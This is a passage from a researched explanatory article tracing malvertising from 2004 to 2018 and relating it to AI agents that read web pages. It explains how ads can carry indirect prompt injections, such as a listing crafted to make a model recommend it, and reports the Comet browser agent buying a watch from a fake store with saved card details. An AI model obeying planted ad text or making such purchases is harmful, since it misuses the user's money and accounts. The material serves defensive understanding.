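# What the history of malicious advertising teaches about content aimed at AI agents

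## How an ad reaches a reader, and how an AI agent reads it

Malicious advertising, or malvertising, is the use of online advertising to deliver malware, scams or other harm. The attacker buys or hijacks advertising space on sites that people already visit, and so reaches strangers without having to lure them anywhere first. *Fraud in the Open Display Advertising Market*, a study that the British consumer group Which? commissioned from the firm Beruku, uses the word more narrowly and excludes plain scam ads.

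A growing share of the readers on those sites are AI agents, language models that read pages and take actions on a user's behalf. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. On Cloudflare's network, page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025. Whether an agent also receives a page's ads depends on how the ads are delivered and how the agent reads the page.

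### From purchase to screen

Suppose a small company wants to advertise running shoes on news sites. It opens an account with an ad network, which sells advertising space on many sites, or hires an agency that already has an account. The network has no ad to inspect yet, but it can check the name and documents the buyer provides and the means of payment. Later, it can also check the buyer's pattern of spending.

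In its November 2024 guidance on malvertising, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks advertising firms to carry out strong "know your customer" checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Tips to Tackle Malvertising Threat* notes that these checks add friction for every new client. The law firm Osborne Clarke lists the warning signs the guidance refers to: unexplained spikes in activity, activity in regions known for money laundering, and owners who appear on sanctions lists. According to Which?, attackers usually enter the market by setting up fake agencies that build relationships with ad-buying platforms, or by submitting fake ads.

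Next the company submits a creative (the ad's text, image, video or code) and a landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks. A reviewer can then compare what the ad promises with where it leads. The Google Ads review covers the headline, description, keywords, destination, images and video, and usually takes no more than one business day, according to Google's *About the ad review process*. Google also runs an exchange programme, Authorized Buyers, for firms that bid on ad space in bulk. Its review may look at the advertiser's website, use of cookies and technology vendors, according to Google's *Learn the ad approval process*. Under both systems, editing an ad sends it back for review.

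The rule has a gap for private deals. A creative needs a manual review before it can compete in the exchange's open auction, but according to Google's *View creatives*, it can run in private deals while awaiting that review if it is otherwise approved.

The reviewer sees more than anyone else in the chain, but sees the landing page only as the advertiser's server delivered it on that occasion. Attackers exploit this by cloaking, which means deceptively serving different visitors different pages at the same address. Some of the reviewer's evidence also comes from outside the ad. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Review Process Uses AI & Human Evaluation For Policy Violations* reported that Google combines AI with human evaluation and draws on user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings. Users can complain about an ad only after they have encountered it.

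Once approved, the shoe ad can be shown to readers. When someone opens a news page, the page requests an ad. An ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions single ad views while the page loads, turns this request into a "bid request" and sends it to many bidders at once. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google's exchange waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for an answer and discards anything later. Each answer contains a price and a creative. In the example in Google's *Real-time Bidding*, the highest bid wins and its creative goes into the page.

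During the auction, bidders learn a good deal about the reader, who learns nothing about them. The privacy group EPIC lists device identifiers, network address, postal code, GPS location and browsing history among the data in a bid request. The publisher, which runs the news site, can set restrictions in advance. Google's *Creative fields* explains that the exchange compares these at bidding time with the attributes its review detected in each creative, so the filter is only as good as that review. No person could inspect the ads at the speed of these auctions, so any human check has to happen before or after bidding. PubMatic, one of the larger firms selling publishers' space, processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day by PPC Land's count.

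Firms also resell ad views to one another, so the exchange may be offering space that has already passed through one or two other sellers. A bid request can therefore include a record of every system that handled the view. According to Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for DSPs*, the last entry in that record is the seller that sends the request. A buyer can use the record to trace the sellers, but a publisher can't use it to find out who is behind an ad, because it doesn't list advertisers. Which? concluded that the firms in between get paid even when a fraudulent ad reaches the page, so they have little reason to find out who the advertiser is. That study rests on seven interviews, a literature review and some monitoring of criminal forums, so it is better evidence about incentives than about how often any given firm ignores fraudulent ads.

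Finally, the browser loads the winning creative. If the creative contains code, that code can load more code from other companies. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) collects figures for third-party content in general. Third parties appear on 92% of web pages, the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them, and about half of all sites display content that they did not load themselves. The browser tracks the origin of each document and script and stops code from one origin reading or changing another's content, but it cannot check whether the advertised shoes exist. The last party who can check is the reader, who sees the finished ad, any label marking it as sponsored and, after a click, the address of the landing page.

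### What a bad ad can do

Some ads attack the device. A script inside an ad runs as soon as the browser loads it, and a hostile script can force the browser to another page or use a flaw in the software to install malware. Which? cites a criminal group called eGobbler that hijacked roughly 1.16 billion ad views in under two months of 2019 to redirect people this way. The outcome depends on whether the code runs and what the browser lets it do, and hardly at all on the judgement of the person, or AI model, using the browser.

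Other ads need no malicious code because they work by deceiving the reader. Which?'s *How scammers use ads to target you on trusted websites* describes a vaguely worded ad on Yahoo's website that led to a copy of a BBC news page with an invented story about the consumer champion Martin Lewis, and from there to a cryptocurrency trading platform that asked for personal details. Yahoo replied that it leaves advertiser checks to its advertising partner, Taboola, so the company whose name people trusted was not vetting the advertisers. AI agents can also be deceived. Iqbal recounts a test in which Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in some runs bought a watch from a fake Walmart store with the user's saved card details.

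An ad can also carry an instruction that a model follows. The browser handles it as ordinary text or part of an image, so it finds nothing to block. A person may never see the instruction or may ignore it, and it does harm only if a model reads it and acts on it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI to find an apartment. One listing contains text crafted to make the model recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. OpenAI later described such attacks as combining a way to influence the system with a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. An ad gives the attacker a way to influence the agent, at a price set by auction, and the user supplies the capability by giving the agent accounts and permissions.

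### How agents read a page

Agents differ in how much of a page they receive. A fetching agent downloads a page's text and usually doesn't run its scripts. A browser-driving agent operates a full browser, so it loads ads and can click them.

Anthropic's tool for its Claude models is a typical fetching agent. It retrieves the full text of a page or PDF but, as Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* states, does not support sites that build their content with JavaScript, the language of web scripts. Chen and colleagues tested the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from the outside by building web pages that contained unguessable codes and asking each service to quote them. All three services returned every code that was in the plain page text. When the codes appeared only after a script ran, no service returned them, and no fetcher even requested the separate script file. The services also failed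 to return codes written in readable form inside a script block, which suggests that the fetchers remove such blocks before the model sees the page.

Many ads never reach an agent that fetches a page without running its scripts. On a typical news page, the ad slot holds a short script that asks an exchange for an ad. If the script doesn't run, no request goes out, so there is no auction and no ad comes back. An ad that the publisher writes into the page's own text, such as a sponsored article, does reach the agent, as do comments, reviews and seller listings. A few publishers now also sell sponsored text that they serve only to agents.

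Some fetchers do run scripts. In an undated test, Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* gave twelve assistants a page with a false number in its text and a script that replaced it with the true one. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the four other American assistants reported the false number. DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral reported the true one, and the server's logs showed that they had run the script. One prompt per assistant is limited evidence, but the logs are hard to dismiss. The test page carried no ads, so the test doesn't show whether these five set off ad auctions.

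Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identify themselves in the User-Agent string, the name a program sends to a website, which anyone can copy. xAI's fetcher sends the string of an ordinary browser. A site can therefore easily recognise some agents, and treat them differently from people, but not others. All three services also reuse a copy of a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question. After a page changed, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the change in about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's lagged by a day or more, so a planted instruction could keep reaching users after the site had deleted it.

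A browser-driving agent meets the page much as a person does: the scripts run, the auction takes place and the ad appears. The agent's software then has to turn the result into something a language model can take in. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts agents by the form they mainly use:

- The page's code, either as HTML, the markup that the server sends, or as the DOM, the browser's live model of the page, which includes whatever scripts have added.
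- The accessibility tree, a compact description that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. It lists each heading, link, button and form field with its role and label.
- Screenshots, from which the model picks out text and controls by eye, so to speak, and chooses where to click.

*TimeWarp* (2026) shows one old wiki homepage in all of these forms. The accessibility tree is the easiest to follow. It is a numbered list of elements, each marked as a link, a heading or plain text and, where it applies, as clickable. The tree can also be much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a parcel's weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. But many sites label their elements badly or not at all, so designers often combine the tree with screenshots.

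How an agent reads a page determines which ads it can perceive. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that reads only the page's structure may miss words inside an image, including an image ad. An agent that works from screenshots can read those words. An agent that uses both methods understands more pages but also gives an attacker more places to put text. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found in early experiments that agents' responses to ads depended more on machine-readable structure than on visual appeal.

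Whatever the form, the agent works in a loop. Its software collects the current page and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model replies with one step, such as a click on element 7. The software carries out the step and collects the page again. The harm a wrong step can do depends on where the browser runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that live in the user's own browser, with its open sessions and permissions, from those that start a clean browser on the user's machine and those that run on a remote computer. A planted sentence can lead an agent in the user's own browser to act in a logged-in mailbox, while an agent in another setup may have access to almost nothing.

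### Why a model may obey an ad

Prompt injection means placing text in content so that a model obeys it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces how the idea then widened. The first public cases involved people typing at a model directly, but in February 2023 Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that an attacker could plant the text in material that the model would later retrieve for someone else. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and a hostile ad is one form of it.

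The weakness is that a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that it processes. Markers may show where the page begins, but they are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat what follows as information rather than instructions.

Older software had a similar problem and solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers now pass the field's contents separately from the command, so the database can never execute them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that no such fix exists for language models, because under the surface "there is only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that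 it holds the user's authority and a stranger can trick it into using that authority for the stranger's purposes.

OpenAI instead compares prompt injection to phishing and other scams aimed at people. The two comparisons suggest somewhat different remedies. If injection resembles a scam, training a model to recognise it should help, and OpenAI does train its models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones. If the model is a confusable deputy, it is safer to restrict what it can do while it reads strangers' text, as David C recommends. In practice the positions are close. OpenAI also limits what its agents may do and calls prompt injection a long-term challenge that will need continual work. Neither OpenAI nor David C expects training alone to solve the problem. Even a model that ranks instructions well does so through learned behaviour, without the hard barrier that the database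 has.

Advertising makes the problem worse because the browser's barriers don't extend to the model. The browser limits what content can do based on its type and origin, so an ad in its own frame cannot press the shop's checkout button. But once the agent's software has turned the page into text, the ad and the button are, in Iqbal's words, "both just text", and the ad's wording may persuade the agent to press the button. Chrome's agent hides frames from origins unrelated to the task. That helps with ads that stay in their frames, but a third party's script can also write directly into the main page, and the browser then treats the result as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard attribution misassigned 58.7% of third-party elements in this way.

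### Checks on the ad and checks that need a person

Iqbal observes that the web's security model assumes that a human is behind each action. Browsers require a real click before they allow a pop-up, ask before a site may use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. Advertising has similar safeguards, such as the sponsored label and the complaint form. All of these safeguards depend on a person who is looking at the page and can become suspicious. OpenAI's agent briefly restores this human check when it asks for confirmation before a purchase, but the person may not have seen the ad that led to the purchase.

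The know-your-customer check, the review of the creative and the publisher's filter, by contrast, take place before the page reaches anyone. In principle they protect a machine as well as a person, provided that the reviewer looks for text aimed at machines. Some controls also depend on people, as Google's review does when it relies on complaints from those who saw the ad. The question for each control the industry has built since the early 2000s is therefore whether it checks the ad or its buyer, or depends on what a person sees, notices or does.

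## 2004 to 2018: ads that carried malware, and the first checks on advertisers

In one of the earliest ad attacks on record, the attacker did not buy an ad, so no check on advertisers could have stopped it. Early on Saturday 20 November 2004, a hacker broke into Falk eSolutions, whose banner ads appeared on hundreds of websites, according to eWeek's *IE Exploit Targets Banner Ad Servers*. The hacker targeted a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests across several ad servers. According to Falk eSolutions' *Falk statement on Bofra attack* (2004), the machine began diverting about one in 30 banner requests to a server belonging to the television channel Comedy Central. A file there tried to exploit a flaw in Internet Explorer.

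The attacker had probably broken into the Comedy Central server first, according to *Bofra/IFrame After Action Review* by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that tracks internet attacks. A member of the public raised the alarm by email, and within an hour Falk had heard about the problem from The Register, a technology news site that carried its banners. A mailing-list post, *more on Bofra exploit hits The Register ad serving supplier* (Farber, 2004), reproduces The Register's estimate of the damage. Between 6.10am and 12.30pm, 11,660 people visited the site using Windows and Internet Explorer 6. They viewed about three pages each, and one request in 30 returned a rogue ad, for a total of roughly 1,170. Falk replaced the machine and added a tool that watches for redirects to unknown or infected files. Because the tool checks how an ad is delivered, it works the same way whoever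 is reading the page.

By July 2006, attackers were using the ads themselves to infect computers. A banner for DeckOutYourDeck.com ran for about a week on the social network MySpace and elsewhere. Its image exploited a Windows flaw to install adware when someone simply viewed the page. Microsoft had released a patch in January, but many people had not installed it. Haskins (2006), in *MySpace Banner Ad Infects Million Users*, reported that Michael La Pilla, an analyst at the security firm iDefense, had traced the installer to a server where the attackers' own counter showed that it had reached 1.07 million PCs. The advertised site was clean, as Help Net Security's *Protecting MySpace users against ad-based exploits* pointed out, so a reviewer who only followed the link would have found nothing wrong.

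MySpace's chief security officer replied that ad networks had distributed the banner to more than a thousand other sites. CITP Blog's *Banner Ads Launch Security Attacks* suggested that week that MySpace had presumably chosen to vet the agencies it dealt with and rely on them to vet the ads. But those agencies also took ads from other agencies, and the more they automated these deals, the fewer people could notice a harmful ad. In a comment under the post, a MySpace user claimed to have complained several times about the same banner two months earlier, without result. If that is true, at least one viewer noticed the ad well before the security industry did.

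A year later, attackers got malicious ads through an exchange that did scan for them. Right Media, which Yahoo had just bought, ran a content checker named Media Guard. From 8 August 2007 until early September, more than 70 of its ad servers delivered infected banners, according to ClickZ's *Ad Exchange Right Media Is Used to Spread a Virus* (2007). The Register (2007) cited an estimate by the security firm ScanSafe that the exchange had served them 12 million times, on sites including MySpace, Bebo and The Sun. Virus Bulletin's *Infectious flash adverts displayed on major sites* (2007) reported that the malicious code detected Media Guard's requests and hid from them. Yahoo then banned the creative from its exchange but told Search Engine Land that it could not control what happened elsewhere (*Yahoo's Right Media Serves Up Trojan Ads For Three Weeks*), so the attacker could still offer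 the same file to another exchange.

In December 2007, *Malvertising* (Salusky, 2007) described ads that carried malware as still fairly new. Most of the cases Salusky knew of used Flash, a format for animated ads that could contain code.

### Harmless first, hostile later

In September 2009, someone posing as the internet telephone company Vonage bought ads on The New York Times' website. The newspaper's own sales staff sold the space, according to *Malware Ads Hit New York Times*. For about a week the ads looked like ordinary Vonage ads. Possibly late on Friday 11 September, they began to show pop-ups that warned of viruses on the reader's computer and led to malware presented as antivirus software. The New York Times said in *Times Site Was Victim of a Malicious Ad Swap* that the same attack had targeted several news organisations.

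The New York Times had accepted Vonage ads before. Staff believed this campaign also came from Vonage, so they let the advertiser deliver it through an outside company that the paper had not vetted, according to the explanation quoted in Daring Fireball's *NYTimes.com Delivered Malware Through Rogue Ad Server* (2009). That arrangement made the swap possible. When an advertiser hosts its own ads, the publisher receives only an address from which each reader's browser fetches the ad. Whoever controls the server at that address can replace the ad at any time without editing the publisher's page.

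A single check at sign-up misses this because it happens too early. At best, it shows who the buyer appeared to be that day, and a review of the creative shows what the server sent on the day of the review. Even a rule that sends edited ads back for review, such as Google's current one, works only if the network learns of the edit. The week of harmless ads also helps the attacker by giving the account a clean record.

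Attackers could also hide malicious code behind an ad that passed inspection. DoubleClick, a large ad-serving company, examined an ad from a firm that was trying to sign deals directly with publishers. The ad itself was clean, but it called an external file, which called something else, and the chain of calls led to a malware site. eWeek's *DoubleClick Serves Up Vast Malware Blitz* reported that DoubleClick then began scanning the ads in its systems, which it described as a service to customers and a way to protect its reputation. In this view, the sites that showed the ads were still ultimately responsible for them.

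The New York Times responded by barring advertisers from using unfamiliar outside vendors. The rule was sensible, but it protected only one newspaper. The Daily Mail's site had carried ads for fake antivirus software in December 2008, and Newsweek had also shown malicious banners, according to SC Magazine's *New York Times inadvertently sold ad space to hackers*. *All the malware that's fit to print* (Edge, 2009) described a problem for anyone running a website, since ad networks typically serve the ads. Microsoft filed five lawsuits over malicious ads that month, but one of its attorneys said it was not clear where the people responsible were, according to Consumerist's *Microsoft Goes After Malicious Ad Suppliers* (2009).

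Unlike the MySpace banner, which attacked the machine, the fake virus warning had to deceive the reader. Both kinds of attack continued for years, and a scanner that looked for hostile code was better suited to catching attacks like the banner.

### Detecting attacks from the delivery chain

Attackers can easily change or disguise an ad's content, but they have less control over the chain of servers that delivers it. In *Knowing Your Enemy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012) therefore built MadTracer, a detector that mostly ignores an ad's content and examines its delivery route.

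Their crawler visited the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days from 21 June to 30 September 2011. It loaded each page three times per visit to collect different ads. It presented itself as Internet Explorer 6, an old browser that attackers favoured. Of the home pages, 53,100 led to advertising. The crawler recorded almost 25 million redirection chains, the sequences of addresses that a browser passes through to reach content. Two existing scanners, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft Forefront, found that 286 of the home pages led to something malicious.

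In one attack, a hostile ad reached a games site through Google and DoubleClick. The site's home page requested an ad from them, and they passed the request to adsloader.com, a smaller ad network that the attackers had set up under a name close to that of a real ad company. It displayed an ordinary image and used an invisible frame to send the browser to a fake virus scanner. The campaign reached 65 publishers' pages in two months, rotating through more than 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting servers and 84 fake scanners. Google Safe Browsing caught four of the redirecting servers and 11 of the fake scanners, and no blocklist caught any of the malicious ad networks.

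Such resale was common. About 64% of the malicious routes involved more than one ad network. DoubleClick appeared on 101 of the malicious routes but connected directly to a malicious server on only eight. The other 93 included at least one more ad network, so vetting its direct partners would have protected DoubleClick only to a limited extent.

Li and colleagues then compared malicious chains with the rest and found several differences:

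- **Length.** Malicious chains had 8.11 addresses on average, against 3.59 for ad chains overall.
- **Role.** Public lists used by ad blockers identified the great majority of servers on ad chains as belonging to publishers or the ad business. They did not recognise 91.6% of the malicious ones.
- **Age.** Most malicious domains had registrations that ran out within a year, and many dated from 2011 itself.
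- **Popularity.** Nearly 80% of the malicious servers appeared only rarely in the crawl, and they tended to appear next to companies with which they had no regular dealings.
- **Clustering.** Three unrecognised servers in a row occurred on 15.53% of the malicious chains and on only 0.23% of the others.

None of these signs is strong evidence alone, because honest new companies also have young domains and few partners. When Li and colleagues applied the features to one server at a time, more than 85% of the alarms were false. MadTracer therefore examines three neighbouring servers together. It labels each server with six attributes: how common it is, how common its link to the previous server is, its role, the length of its domain registration, whether the domain comes from a free provider, and whether the address matches patterns from known attacks. A decision tree, which learns a series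 of yes-or-no tests from examples, turned these labels into 82 rules. The bad examples came from the two scanners, and the good ones were routes used for more than a month.

Over the whole study, including a further crawl in October, MadTracer flagged 9,568 malicious routes and 617 home pages, more than 1% of the pages with ads. About 5% of the flagged routes were false alarms. Li and colleagues reported that MadTracer found 15 times as many routes as the two scanners combined, but the October results show that this ratio depends heavily on the type of attack.

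| Attack type, October 2011 | Routes MadTracer flagged | False alarms among them | Routes the two scanners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware installed without a click | 627 | 87 | 216 |
| Click fraud | 3,422 | 125 | 42 |

Most of MadTracer's advantage over the scanners came from detecting click fraud, in which hacked or fraudulent sites generate ad clicks that no person made. Click fraud mainly costs advertisers money. For attacks that install malware on the reader's machine, MadTracer caught about two and a half times as many as the scanners, excluding false alarms. It also missed 46 routes that the scanners caught.

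The crawler never clicked on an ad, so it missed attacks that begin only after a click. It visited only home pages, from 12 network addresses, and some attackers would not attack the same address twice. It also reconstructed chains partly by searching scripts for domain names, which can fail when the code is disguised. The figure of more than 1% of home pages is therefore probably too low for those sites, but it doesn't measure any one reader's chance of meeting an attack.

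### How many ads were malicious

Between 31 December 2013 and 4 January 2014, visitors to Yahoo's website received malicious ads. In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) cite a report by the security firm Fox-IT and estimate that the ads caused 27,000 infections an hour. This estimate is based on an assumed infection rate of 9%, which is typical, and implies that about 300,000 visitors an hour were exposed. Zarras and colleagues took the case as evidence that a famous site does not protect its visitors better than other sites do.

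Their own study counted ads instead of home pages. For three months, a crawler using Firefox visited each site on its list daily, loading a page five times, and collected 673,596 different ads. The list combined popular, unpopular and randomly chosen sites with a feed of sites that had previously behaved maliciously. The team counted an ad as malicious if it met any of several tests: its code behaved like a known attack in an emulated browser, its domain appeared on more than five of 49 blocklists, or a download it offered failed a scan by multiple antivirus products. They found 6,601 incidents, or about 1% of the ads.

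The tests detected no malicious ads from some networks, but at a few others, more than a third of the ads served were malicious. Most of these networks were small. But one network that supplied almost 3% of all ads in the sample also served a significant number of the malicious ones, so size did not guarantee good filtering. The 10,000 most popular sites showed 82.3% of the malicious ads and 76.6% of all ads, which suggests that attackers went where the most ads were shown.

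Zarras and colleagues also followed ad space as networks resold it to one another in successive auctions. A legitimate ad passed through at most 15 auctions, and a malicious one through as many as 30. Chains of more than 15 auctions made up only 2% of the malicious cases. In these chains, well-known networks took part in the early rounds, while the last rounds typically involved only networks that the researchers had already found serving malicious ads. Some networks bought and sold the same space several times.

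The 1% figure could be too low or too high. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents were blocklist matches, so the count could easily miss a new attack from an unlisted domain. The crawler used Firefox, and 57 of the 126 infected pages that Li and colleagues revisited showed nothing malicious to that browser. The tests looked mainly for malware, suspicious redirects and known bad domains, so they would miss most ads that merely lied about an investment or a product. On the other hand, the sample included sites with a bad history, which probably raised the share above what an ordinary reader would encounter.

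Both crawls looked at ads that arrived through websites. Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser, can also insert ads into pages without the site or its ad network placing them. *Understanding Malvertising Through Ad-Injecting Browser Extensions* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2015) examined 18,030 extensions downloaded from Google's Chrome store in March 2014. The researchers' software loaded each page with and without an extension, compared the two versions and clicked on whatever the extension had added. It found 292 extensions that inserted ads, and 56 of these, with 602,417 users in total, showed ads that led to malware.

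On the 1,000 most popular sites, about 4% of the ads inserted by extensions were malicious, and none of the sites' own ads were. The result for the sites' own ads isn't directly comparable with Zarras and colleagues' 1%, because Xing and colleagues visited only very popular sites and counted an ad as malicious only if its landing page offered a program that antivirus software recognised as malware. Their method could not detect attacks without such a download, and it covered only extensions in the official store.

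The inserted ads came mostly from networks outside the mainstream. Of 67 domains that supplied ads to these extensions, 16 delivered malicious ads, and 13 of those delivered only malicious ads. Publishers could not have protected their readers by vetting advertisers, because these ads never passed through the publishers' ad networks. Google could act because it controlled the extension store. When it removed several popular extensions in May 2014, lookups of the ad network they used fell sharply, and so did lookups of a site that supplied malware. Xing and colleagues consider the simultaneous fall strong evidence, but not proof, of a causal link.

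### Scanning, blocklists and warnings

By 2014, the larger exchanges scanned creatives, banned the malicious ones they caught and could close an advertiser's account. But Right Media's experience had shown that a creative could be written to detect a scanner. Timing limited scanning just as seriously. According to Malwarebytes' *Real-Time Bidding and Malvertising* (2015), an ad might be malicious only for certain users in one country at a certain time of day, so even a very good test laboratory would struggle to catch it.

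Blocklists were often too slow. In Li and colleagues' data, a malicious domain was active for about three days on average, and Google Safe Browsing reported malicious routes 10.5 days later than MadTracer when both caught them. Many attackers would therefore have moved to a new domain before the old one was listed. Li and colleagues suggested that ad networks use MadTracer to identify malicious resellers, and that browsers warn readers when they begin to follow a suspicious chain.

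Exchanges also had little protection against an ad that a competitor had already rejected. Zarras and colleagues proposed a shared blocklist of malicious ads, so that an attacker could not take a rejected ad to the next network. They also wanted the industry to temporarily ban from resale auctions any network that delivered malicious ads, which would give networks a financial reason to filter properly. The blocklist would be weak against attackers who replaced an ad after approval, because each network would have accepted the harmless version. But a list of offending buyers and sellers would still be useful after the ad had changed.

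Many warnings came from security researchers outside the ad business, who noticed an attack, told the ad network and waited for it to act. *Large Malvertising Campaign Takes on Yahoo!* (2015), by the security firm Malwarebytes, describes an attack through Yahoo's own ad network that began on 28 July. Yahoo acted as soon as it was told, and the campaign had ended by the time the report appeared on 3 August. This worked well for a single incident, but it depended on outsiders detecting the attack after it had begun.

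The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on these problems in May 2014 and discussed the Yahoo attack of that winter. Its staff report, *Online Advertising and Hidden Hazards to Consumer Security and Data Privacy*, found that the industry's complexity made it hard to hold anyone accountable for malware in ads, and that the firms involved might have too little incentive to prevent such attacks.

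### Real-time bidding and resale

Real-time bidding made it cheaper to reach chosen readers and easier for small advertisers to enter the market, and attackers benefited from both. In its April 2015 case study, Malwarebytes followed a loan advertiser that joined a self-service ad agency connected to several exchanges. The advertiser had registered its domains through an anonymising service in the Bahamas. When its bid won, the reader's browser fetched the loan ad from the advertiser's own server, which also loaded a hidden frame leading to the Angler exploit kit. An exploit kit is a ready-made package that looks for flaws in a visitor's browser or plug-ins and uses them to install malware. The ad appeared on well-known sites, including weather.com and the electronics shop Newegg.

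The advertiser may not have operated the malware. Malwarebytes describes a trade in which one group poses as an advertiser to buy ad views, then sells the resulting visitors to another group, such as the operators of an exploit kit or a scam. If an ad agency notices, it may close the first group's account, but the group can open another there or elsewhere. If the group spends a lot, the agency may only issue a warning.

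Malwarebytes recommended that agencies screen advertisers more closely, treat anonymous accounts as a warning sign and host the ads on their own servers. A campaign that August showed the limits of closer screening. The attackers posed as companies whose websites had existed for years, some of them listed in the Better Business Bureau's directory of North American businesses. A check that looked only for new domains or missing company details would have passed them. The visible ads contained nothing malicious either, according to Malwarebytes' *Large Malvertising Campaign Goes (Almost) Undetected* (2015). The attackers again served the ads from their own machines, which let them send selected browsers to Angler through encrypted connections.

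The campaign ran mostly without interruption for almost three weeks. It passed through DoubleClick, AppNexus and several smaller networks and reached eBay's British site, the Drudge Report and Answers.com. Many of the networks that accepted the fake companies were smaller ones with direct ties to the major networks, so each party could truthfully say it had dealt with a known partner. The exchange that ran the auction might have had no direct contact with the buyer, and the publisher might never have heard of the network that accepted the buyer.

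Three years later, a hacker or group of hackers exploited the chain by posing as a publisher rather than an advertiser. Check Point Research's *A Malvertising Campaign of Secrets and Lies* (2018) named the attacker Master134. Master134 broke into more than 10,000 sites that ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for managing websites, and redirected their visitors to its own server. It then sold those visits as advertising space to Adsterra, a network based in Cyprus. Adsterra sold them on to the resellers ExoClick, EvoLeads and AdventureFeeds, whose own clients included the operators of exploit kits and fake technical-support sites.

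The winning bidder paid a reseller, the reseller paid Adsterra, and Adsterra paid Master134, while the visitors moved in the opposite direction. Check Point found it suspicious that the buyers were always criminals, since honest advertisers should have won some of the auctions. It speculated that the criminals paid Master134 directly and that Master134 used the ad networks to disguise where the visitors came from, but its report contains no record of direct payments.

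TechTarget's *Inside 'Master134'* connected eight advertising firms to the campaign. Many of them said they had not known about the activity and had suspended the offending accounts when they learned of it. None would name the clients, citing privacy policies and regulations. An anonymous security executive told TechTarget that the firms probably didn't know but had built their businesses so that they wouldn't have to, because they earned money from volume. A representative of AdKernel, one of the eight, conceded that networks dislike losing ad views because they too are paid for each one.

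The evidence does not establish what each firm knew. Check Point withdrew one reseller's name two days after publication, saying further investigation had shown the reseller was not involved. TechTarget's *Examining the role of ad networks in malvertising threats* describes a network that successfully lobbied to have its name removed. Public scanning services were little help, since all 67 engines on one of them rated two of the campaign's domains as clean.

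The exposure had limited consequences. Check Point saw less hijacked traffic reaching the exploit kits, but Master134 moved to other ad networks. More than six months after the report, Check Point's researchers had seen no sign that Adsterra had changed its behaviour, and TechTarget found Adsterra and ExoClick still sponsoring or exhibiting at industry events. Hackread's *Vane Viper Malvertising Network Posed as Legit Adtech in Global Scams* reports that the security firm Infoblox later concluded that PropellerAds, another of the eight, had actively delivered malware itself. If so, asking PropellerAds to vet its customers would have meant relying on a participant in the attack.

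## Cloaking: showing the ad reviewer a different page

An attacker who buys from an honest ad network still has to get past its review. In the fake Vonage campaign, the attacker ran harmless ads for a week and then swapped them for malicious ones. Cloaking lets an attacker put the harmful page online from the first day, because the server sends it only to visitors who look like customers and sends reviewers a harmless page.

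### From search results to ads

Cloaking began as a way to deceive search engines. A search engine collects pages with a program called a crawler and ranks them by what the crawler finds. The text that ranks best is often not what a seller wants customers to read, so some sites sent the crawler one page and people another. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term to at least 1999, when firms that sell higher search rankings began using it.

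Early detectors compared two copies of a page. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) used one copy downloaded by a crawler and one by a browser, filtered out unlikely cases and passed the rest to a classifier. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) studied spam pages that appeared only to people who had clicked on a search result, so an investigator who typed in the address would see nothing wrong.

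Wang, Savage and Voelker measured how common cloaking was between March and August 2011. Their system searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for trending terms every four hours and for medicines every day. It opened each of the top 100 results three times, posing as a searcher clicking the result, as Google's crawler, and as someone who had not come from a search page, such as the site's owner. It discarded pages whose copies were nearly identical, about 90% of the total. For the rest, it compared the searcher's copy with the excerpt shown in the search results, which comes from the crawler's copy. It then compared the structure of the searcher's and crawler's copies.

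Cloaking varies so much by search term that no single percentage describes the web. For trending terms, cloaked pages made up 1.11% of Google's results up to early May, 0.84% of Yahoo's and 0.25% of Bing's. For medicines, the averages were 9.4%, 7.7% and 4.0%, and for one query about Viagra, 61% of Google's results were cloaked. Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending terms dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. But more than 80% of the pages were still cloaking a week later, and people could still reach them in other ways.

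The system could identify itself as Google's crawler but did not use Google's network addresses, so a site that checked the address could detect the impostor. The system could still detect the cloaking, because the harmless page the site sent the impostor differed from the scam it sent a person. In a sample of 20,000 cloaked pages, Wang and colleagues found that more than half checked for Google's addresses, and their system had detected all of these. But the sample included only pages already known to cloak, so it can't show how many others escaped detection.

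Cloaking is simpler in ads than in search results because advertisers pay for their position. The harmless page they show the reviewer only has to pass review, not rank well.

### How a site recognises a reviewer

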